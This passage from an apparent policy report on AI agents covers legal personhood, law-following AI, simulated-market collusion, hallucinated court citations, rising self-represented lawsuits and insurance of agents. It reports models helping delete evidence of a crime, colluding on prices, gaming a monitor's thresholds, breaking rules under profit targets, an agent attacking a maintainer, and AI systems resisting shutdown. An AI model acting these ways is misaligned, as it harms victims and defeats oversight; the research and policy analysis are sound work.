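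Registering a company doesn't necessarily reveal who owns it, either. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

### Legal personhood and AI rights

Legal personhood would let an agent own property and be sued. A government could require, for example, a $50,000 deposit in the agent's name before the agent did business. A victim could then claim the deposit without finding the operator. The agent wouldn't need to be conscious to have legal personhood, just as a company doesn't.

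In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use the status to escape liability. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood. An agent would have a deposit to compensate victims only if somebody paid for it, and if that person is willing to be named, the victim could sue them instead. Personhood would add little to compulsory insurance except in the rare case of an agent that earned its own money and kept running after its operator lost interest in it.

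In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans and future AI systems with goals of their own could each have reason to strike first, because the humans might switch the system off and it might act to prevent them. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5 to the attacker and nothing to the victim, and a fight is worth 1 to each. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could also trade. If trade raised the value of peace to 6 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, so these rights alone would not guarantee peace.

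One reply is that the argument works only while an AI system gains more from trade than it could take by force, which becomes less likely as the system grows more powerful. The rights would also let it build up money and allies, which would make a later attack easier. And the argument has little bearing on an agent like Rathbun, whose goals came largely from a text file its operator supplied.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). People live peacefully among strangers whose values they don't share because everyone obeys the same laws. Hanson compared a future with much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to, where a pensioner may have few useful skills but can live well if the inhabitants respect property. If the robots relied on the same property law to keep peace among themselves, they would have a reason to respect humans' property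 too. But the robots could write a law that protected only their own property. The United States, similarly, enforced contracts among its citizens throughout the nineteenth century while breaking many of its treaties with Native American nations.

### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would carry out crimes that many human employees would refuse to commit or would report. Their proposal would give agents legal duties but not rights. This is attractive for agents with no known owner, because the restraint is part of the model and works whether or not anyone can find the operator.

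An operator with an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore the law, so the restraint is easiest to remove where it would be most useful. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute raises a different objection, that no fixed set of rules can capture norms that people continually revise in their dealings with one another. On this view, an agent also needs to notice when others disapprove of what it does, work out why and change its behaviour. Rathbun published an apology after the criticism but left its original attack online.

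*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) defends something like the duty that O'Keefe and co-authors want. It argues that sanctions will fail against an agent told to maximize profit within the law, because the agent may find loopholes that no human would notice or even understand. Only an agent that regarded itself as bound by the law would refrain from exploiting them. The paper accepts that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent or tell it apart from one that merely behaves well in tests.

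Many models do not meet even the simpler standard of refusing to help with an obvious crime. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found fraud, confronted the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the agent to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models complied in at least five of ten attempts. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. This was a single invented scenario, and several of the models were already old, but the differences between models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over this behaviour.

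### Penalties in simulated markets

Economists can test whether agents respond to penalties by having the agents run competing firms. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. Two agents, each representing a firm, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. They could raise their profits by each taking one product and leaving the other to the rival. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash play against themselves and one another, and ran 90 simulations under each set of rules.

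| Rules | Simulations with severe collusion | Simulations with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71.1% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when it was in place. Under the third set of rules, a program monitored the market and fined offenders 35 per cent of a round's profit, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent. It issued 427 fines and sanctioned or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 simulations, so the agents mostly changed their behaviour after enforcement began.

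Penalties deter human firms in the same way, but the conditions in this study were unusually favourable to enforcement. The program saw every decision and knew which firm had made it, and no firm could leave and return under a new name. An agent without a traceable owner could act without being identified and return under a new name. The program also judged collusion partly by market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same measures to assess the results. Some agents may have learned to stay below the program's thresholds without actually competing.

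Prices respond in a similar way. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices and scored them on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Without regulation, the average was 0.569. A warning that the authorities were monitoring the market reduced it to 0.242, and a penalty that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 0.080. Nobody told the agents about the penalty, so they saw only lower profits. But each figure comes from seven runs of one model, and adding a reminder to the instructions that lower prices usually sell more brought the index below zero without any regulator.

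High prices don't always mean agents are colluding. In a cartel, members keep prices up because the others will punish anyone who undercuts them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for this by copying a simulated market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing the rival's behavior in the two markets. Of nine models that set prices from instructions alone, only one punished the cut. Others kept prices high through crude rules, such as ones that depended on the currency unit. A competition authority looking for an agreement would find none, although customers would still be overpaying.

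Collusion may also be harder to sustain outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that it weakens when some agents give more weight to immediate profit than others do. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) ran a different kind of simulation, in which consequences affected agents' behavior more than the wording of their instructions. Groups of six agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, needed energy to keep operating and could earn it by working. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often they helped one another. When the researchers made energy worthless but still displayed it, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched groups. The sample is small, but the result fits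 the idea that a deposit would influence an agent only if losing it limited what the agent could do next.

### Small fines and profit targets

A fine can also make agents less likely to comply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. Environmental regulations covered the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated firmly that the law required certification and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in 34 per cent of trials. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100 per cent.

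The small fine was a bad deterrent, since breaking the rule always saved $2,400 and only occasionally risked a fine of the same amount. Oddly, the rule worked better with no fine at all. Mentioning the fine seems to have led models to treat it as the price of breaking the rule, as parents did at Israeli day-care centres, where late pick-ups became more common after the centres began charging for them. But GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every trial with the firm wording, with or without the small fine.

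News of enforcement had a large effect on some models. Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of trials when the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, but in 92 per cent after reading that another company had been fined. With the same wording and small fine, a claim that the purchase was urgent reduced compliance to 9 per cent or lower in every model. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials of one imaginary purchase, and no agent actually lost anything. Still, a regulator that publicised its fines might influence agents it could not trace, provided those agents read about the fines.

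Agents also break rules when nobody suggests it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated jobs such as managing investments and setting wages, with 828 cases in all. When agents had a performance target but nobody pressed them to misbehave, 10.1 to 29.5 per cent of their actions broke a rule, depending on the model. GLM-5 had the lowest rate and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had the highest.

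The investment cases limited how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. When a user explicitly asked for a trade above the limit, all eight models refused every time. But when the agents had only a target for returns, two of the models exceeded the limit in more than 90 per cent of their trades, so a developer who tested only whether agents obey illegal orders would have approved both models.

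## Lawyers, courts and the volume of machine-written filings

When a lawyer files a brief that an AI agent wrote, the lawyer signs it, so the court can hold the lawyer responsible without searching for the agent's owner. The legal profession had rules for punishing lawyers who sign filings carelessly long before language models, so courts could start enforcing them at once. Those rules work less well against people who have no licence to lose, and they don't limit how many documents a court receives.

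### How a profession controls its members

American lawyers need a licence, usually from their state's highest court, which can suspend or revoke it. They are also personally responsible for what they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge who finds that the lawyer made no such inquiry can impose a fine, order training or refer the lawyer to the state bar for discipline. Lawyers also have reputations to protect, since they appear before the same judges for years, and Garner, who writes on legal language, points out that no insurance covers a damaged reputation.

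None of this depends on how the lawyer produced the document. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", which in law usually means inventing a case or a quotation. The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit against an airline. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to draft a filing and cited nine cases that did not exist. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements about where the cases came from.

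Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. It had risen to 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. Two days later, Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the entries. Of the 1,492 American ones, 885 (59 per cent) involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers.

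Penalties for lawyers vary a great deal, and often depend on how the lawyer behaved afterwards.

| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | The lawyer noticed the problem, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | A lawyer's side deleted the fake cases but kept the arguments that relied on them | $110,204 in penalties and costs |
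| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | The lawyer was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| *Payne v. State* (Georgia, 2026) | Invented cases involved both a prosecutor and a judge | Six-month ban for the prosecutor from the state's supreme court, and a new decision by the trial court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Lawyers corrected the errors without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

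Some judges impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. People without lawyers usually get a warning, but Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 who had to pay, including one who owed more than $66,000.

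Courts have also started to change their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. According to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), the Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but decided against it. Rule 11 already covers false citations, whatever their source, so a certificate would mainly be a reminder.

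### Have sanctions reduced the rate?

The number of American hallucination cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Rodriguez concludes that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. He proposes letting judges order more compensation for the other side. In hallucination cases, he would also abolish the "safe harbor" that lets a lawyer escape a sanctions motion by withdrawing the filing in time.

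The fines look too small. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1, which is now about a year old, invented 6.57 per cent of its citations. At that rate, a brief with ten citations has about a 49 per cent chance of containing at least one fake. Suppose somebody notices the fakes in half of these briefs. Only 158 of the 587 entries for lawyers (27 per cent) include a payment of more than $1, and the median payment is $3,000. The expected cost of not checking is then about $200 (0.49 × 0.5 × 0.27 × $3,000). A lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour saves $600 by skipping a two-hour check.

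A few large awards make the true average higher, and the lawyer also risks losing clients or a licence. Courts or bars imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. That threat probably deters more lawyers than the fines do, but it didn't stop the lawyers in the database. An analysis of 114 American cases by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where there may be nobody else to check a brief.

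Recorded cases may have increased because AI use has spread and courts now expect lawyers to look for fakes, not necessarily because lawyers have become more careless. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, reported by the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. Charlotin has built an automatic checker from his own data. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions seldom reach the main legal databases, so the recorded cases are an unknown share of the total.

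In 2025 Charlotin's database grew by an average of fewer than two decisions a day. In 2026 it has grown by about five a day, at nearly the same rate before and after May. If AI drafting was still spreading over that period, the rate may have held steady because people had begun to check more carefully, because judges had stopped writing opinions about every fake, or because one researcher can collect only so many decisions.

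Academic publishing has better evidence because researchers have run the same check on papers from different years. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The rate rose between 2023 and 2026, which can't be due to more vigilant readers. Courts could learn whether sanctions work by running a similar check on a random sample of filings from each year.

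### More lawsuits without lawyers

Machine-written filings take up a court's time even when they contain no invented citations or other errors. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers were involved in about 11 per cent of cases from 2005 to 2022, and in 16.8 per cent in the year to September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

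Each case also produces more entries on the court's docket, its list of every filing, order and hearing. By the spring of 2025, cases in which at least one side had no lawyer averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Together with the larger number of cases, this raised total entries per court by 158 per cent. The average rose too in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers may also be using AI to write more.

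The cases still finish about as quickly as before. Judges and their staff may be working harder or giving each document less attention, but the data can't show which.

Whether AI caused the increase is disputed. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial detector, which found AI-written text in 0.1 per cent of those from before 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. This shows that people use AI to write complaints, but not that they would have stayed out of court without it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes, including rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers. It also argues that such detectors are unreliable, and that Shah and Levy blame poor people for using the only help they can afford.

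Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a stronger test by using prisoners, few of whom can use a chatbot, as a comparison group in the same 89 court districts. By 2025 the share of cases with a self-represented party had risen 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after they allowed for an earlier trend. The comparison rules out causes that affected both groups, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not household debt, which mostly affects people outside prison.

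Two other facts make debt less convincing as the main cause. The increase was greatest where a plaintiff has to write a long complaint, as in civil rights cases, and California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form, had no increase. The 2008 financial crisis brought more people to court, but Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* puts that rise at nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013. The recent rise was 86 per cent in three years. AI probably explains a large part of the recent rise, though nobody has shown how much.

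### What people gain from cheap lawsuits

Many of these plaintiffs could not have sued before. Nan Zhong, a software manager, sued four universities, alleging that they rejected his son because of race. He told Law360 Pulse that he had first approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations. None would take the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. They have since partly defeated one university's attempt to have the case against it dismissed.

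Even if each plaintiff's chances stay the same, more lawsuits mean more people who get something. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days in cases without lawyers rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these plaintiffs may have settled for very little, but they would probably have received nothing if they had not sued. Zhang and colleagues report that household spending on legal services has not fallen, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs did not replace a lawyer with a chatbot.

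In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used features such as word choice and sentence length to identify which complaints filed without a lawyer were probably written with AI. These complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. AI did not necessarily make the cases worse, since people whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may be the most likely to ask a chatbot.

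Cohen-Sasson argues that the labour of writing a complaint and a lawyer's discouraging advice used to filter weak claims. AI removes the labour, and chatbots tend to agree with their users rather than discourage them. Some people may have lost claims that a lawyer could have won. One defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff with a viable case who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI, until the court threw the case out. An insurer has sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim.

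### When a court can't keep up

Suppose a court can read 1,000 filings a month and receives 1,500. After a year its backlog is 6,000, and a new filing will wait six months to be read. Federal courts can't add judges themselves, because Congress sets the number and has barely raised it since 1990. The court therefore has to screen filings, charge for them or automate the work, and each choice keeps out some people with good claims.

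**Screening.** Suppose a quick first look takes a tenth as long as a full reading. Looking at all 1,500 filings then takes as long as 150 full readings, which leaves time to read 850 in full. The court must therefore reject 650 filings a month on the quick look alone. If one rejection in twenty is a mistake, more than 30 people a month lose a valid claim that nobody has read in full.

Raising the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit would discourage someone with a strong claim for $600 sooner than someone with a hopeless claim for $1 million. Courts waive the fee for people who can't afford it, and 35.9 per cent of self-represented plaintiffs had a waiver in Cohen-Sasson's data from after ChatGPT's release. If the same share of the 1,500 paid nothing, the fee would have to deter more than half of the others to stop the backlog growing. Ending the waivers would make everyone pay the fee,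 but the poorest would lose access first.

If software let court staff read 50% more filings, the backlog would stop growing without turning anyone away. But interim guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing it, or even creating a lower court that relies mostly on AI to sort the simplest cases. A plaintiff there might lose because of a software error that no judge noticed. Faster decisions could also attract more lawsuits, which would bring back the backlog.

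Checking citations automatically restricts access to justice much less. Liu and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5 on excerpts from legal briefs in which they had planted errors. It caught every non-existent case but only 18.2 per cent of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often omit the official page numbers. They recommend making all court opinions free to read, as Canada largely does. This would also help people without lawyers. New York's rules, for example, hold both them and lawyers responsible for what they sign. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

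### Editors, maintainers and mathematicians

Shah and Levy point out that a federal court can't stop accepting filings when it receives too many, as a magazine can with stories. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions after receiving five times its usual number, many of them machine-written.

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, can also refuse work. The charting project whose maintainer an agent attacked already required a human to vouch for new code. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced they would stop paying for reports of security flaws, after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. Honest researchers lost a source of income, but they can still report flaws. A court could not remove the reward in the same way, because compensation is often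 the reason for suing.

Mathematicians can ask for a proof written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the author describes, and decide whether it is interesting, but nobody has to search hundreds of pages for a mistake. Courts can use software to confirm that a cited case exists, but it can't establish in the same way whether a landlord ignored a tenant's complaints about mould, so somebody still has to read the evidence.

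## Insurers deciding whether to cover AI agents

Unlike courts, which have to accept lawsuits even when they can't keep up with them, insurers can turn away customers whose risk they can't price. Since late 2025, insurers have been deciding whether to cover AI agents. A deployer without insurance may be unable to pay the people its agent harms. An insurer that offers cover can also require precautions, as the Hartford company did with boilers.

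### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects a small premium from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this works only if losses happen by chance and the insurer can estimate how often they will occur and how large they will be. One customer's loss should not coincide with everyone else's. The largest possible loss must have a limit, the premium must be acceptable to both insurer and customer, and customers must not cause losses deliberately or stop taking care.

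Insurers usually estimate losses from past claims, and agents have produced few. As of June 2026, none of the specialist AI policies that Leung and colleagues studied had a published claims history, so outsiders can't tell how often the insurers pay. Past claims also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells insurance for agents.) By AIUC's estimate, recorded AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious, and the data are too noisy to use for setting premiums.

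Insurers have estimated risks without good records before. Early insurers of American nuclear plants put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. Later experience showed that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

A policy also has to define the event that triggers payment. Cyber insurance usually pays after a security event such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. If the agent instead exploits a flaw and exposes customers' data, the company suffers a loss even though nobody broke in. Insurers and policyholders also have to agree on what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended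 on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The same dispute could arise over an agent that gives a thousand customers the same bad advice.

### Writing AI out of ordinary policies

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind, so the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. The industry calls this "silent" cover, and Trout and colleagues estimated that it accounted for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies were still silent.

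Insurers can end the silence by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, issued three optional exclusions for use from January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies, which most businesses carry. Personal and advertising injury includes libel, so a business whose agent published an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh could be uninsured. The definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", so a chatbot that drafts menus and an agent that runs a payroll are treated as the same risk.

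The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes over coverage in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Suppose a restaurant uses AI to write its menu, the menu omits an allergen, and a customer falls ill. The insurer could blame the AI, and the restaurant could blame the cook who didn't check. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to resolve ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer.

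AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to permit AI exclusions, and WR Berkley's would apply to a claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of AI exclusion forms, according to Trout and colleagues. Approval doesn't show that insurers are using the exclusions, but a lawyer quoted in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) thought the growing number of filings meant that they soon would. By November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies while most customers had not checked their policies.

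Exclusions protect insurers from paying for a risk they never priced, but they can also leave a deployer unable to compensate the people its AI agent harms. A firm with $100,000 in assets and a $2 million policy can pay a victim $1 million. If its insurer excludes AI at renewal, the firm can pay only $100,000, and it may not have noticed the change.

### Specialist cover

A smaller group of insurers and agencies sells policies that explicitly cover AI. The table is based on their public descriptions, which Leung and colleagues collected.

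| Seller | What it offers | Start and stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backs a guarantee that a company gives its customers about an AI system's performance | 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | April 2025, up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | Liability for agent failures, linked to an audit | July 2025, up to $50 million |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to deepfakes | December 2025 |
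| HSB, the former Hartford company | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 |

Trout and colleagues think the largest users need 10 to 100 times more than $50 million. The policies are also expensive and often narrow. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions, and found that insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the possible pairings. Insurers advertised cover in 52.7 per cent of those, but their contracts may promise less. The cover on sale also matches recorded harm poorly. Seven products covered "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, which appeared in none of 3,054 public incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. However, drift may be less newsworthy than fraud, so public incidents are an imperfect guide to what businesses lose.

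There is no reliable count of policies sold. "Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies," according to Erin Kenneally, quoted in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, but nothing suggests that she is wrong. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, more than 90 per cent of business leaders said they needed such cover and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it, though their answers didn't commit them to buying it.

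Insurers did not rush to exclude agents after the breaches of July 2026, probably because the escaped agents had caused no reported damage and insurers had little to pay. Claims Journal reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, and that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording. QBE said it would still cover losses when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident, but this leaves unclear whether it would cover losses caused by an agent that already had permission to be in the network. Some executives were discussing exclusions for cases where one model's failure hits many customers at once. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk.

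### Whether insurance makes firms careless

An old objection to insurance is that people take less care when someone else will pay for their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake, and can cut the chance to 0.2 per cent by spending $6,000 on monitoring. An uninsured firm would buy the monitoring because it reduces expected losses by $8,000. If the firm has full insurance at a fixed premium, the monitoring saves it nothing because the insurer bears the losses.

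The insurer could make the firm bear part of any loss, but the firm's share would have to reach $750,000 before monitoring paid for itself, which would leave the firm with very little insurance. A better option is to inspect the firm and take $8,000 off the premium if the monitoring is in place. This is worthwhile only if the inspection costs less than $2,000, the difference between what the monitoring saves and what it costs. Examining an agent by hand may well cost more, so small firms may have to wait for cheaper methods. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what an agent actually did.

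AIUC's answer is an audit standard called AIUC-1. When the company launched, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that safer systems would get better terms. An agent must pass technical tests every quarter to stay certified, and AIUC revises the standard quarterly. AIUC-1 requires particular filters and outside testing to address invented facts, a problem that ISO 42001, a general international standard for managing AI, does not mention. AI News reports that ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance for them after they were certified.

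AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any bad agent they certified. That gives them an incentive to be strict, but a young company that needs customers may care more about immediate sales than future claims. Nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses.

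Insurers have an encouraging record in some trades. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and building codes later required its approval or an equivalent for many products. From the 1980s, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims to find out what was killing patients, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though monitoring equipment was also improving. Cyber insurance is a worse precedent. Trout and colleagues argue that until ransomware losses drove up prices in 2020 and 2021, insurers didn't insist on basic precautions, such as a second login step, because they could lose customers to competitors that didn't require them.

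### When everyone's agent fails at once

Even careful customers can all suffer losses on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a given year, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay between $4 million and $16 million in about 96 years out of 100, and more than $19 million only about once in 300 years.

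Now suppose all thousand firms run the same model, so any failure hits all of them at once. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Expected losses are still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs far more in reserve. European rules, for instance, require an insurer to survive the worst year in 200. The table assumes that investors provide the reserve and want an average return of 8 per cent a year, and it ignores running costs and interest.

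| | Independent failures | Three models, used equally | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly losses | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reserve for the worst year in 200 | $19 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly premium per firm | $11,520 | About $36,700 | $90,000 |

Few firms would pay $90,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $10,000. Spreading the firms across three models that fail independently makes a large loss about three times as likely but only a third as big, which cuts the premium by more than half.

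The real market is closest to the middle column. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on. Each offers several models, and many firms keep a backup from a rival, so a total failure is less likely than in the last column. But different models can share a weakness. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions can spread from agent to agent, although no such attack has yet caused a major loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers.

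For now, insurers limit their risk by capping payouts and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion is hard to apply because, without detailed logs from the customer, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

### Paying for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. In 2024 Trout argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to insure against catastrophic harm, because otherwise they could go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. California already requires robotaxi companies to carry insurance or prove they can pay. But a law can't make insurers sell a policy, so if nobody offers $10 billion of cover, requiring developers to carry that much amounts to banning their models.

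Developers could instead insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual gave discounts to those that did well. Each operator had a reason to care about the others' safety, since another accident could have turned the public against them all. AI developers share that interest, but there are few of them to divide a loss. They also compete far more directly than the electricity companies, which mostly served separate regions, so they may not want a rival's engineers inspecting their models.

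The third proposal is a state backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If a nuclear accident in the United States did $20 billion of damage, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and the owners of all the country's reactors would together pay about the next $13 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide how to compensate victims for the remaining $6.5 billion. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, and the reactor owners have never had to pay their part. If five AI developers had to cover the same $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion.

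Leung and colleagues expect firms to spread their work across several models, and perhaps form mutual insurers, before the government provides a backstop, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to act. Waiting for a disaster can be disruptive, as it was after September 2001, when insurers suddenly excluded terrorism from their policies, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in.

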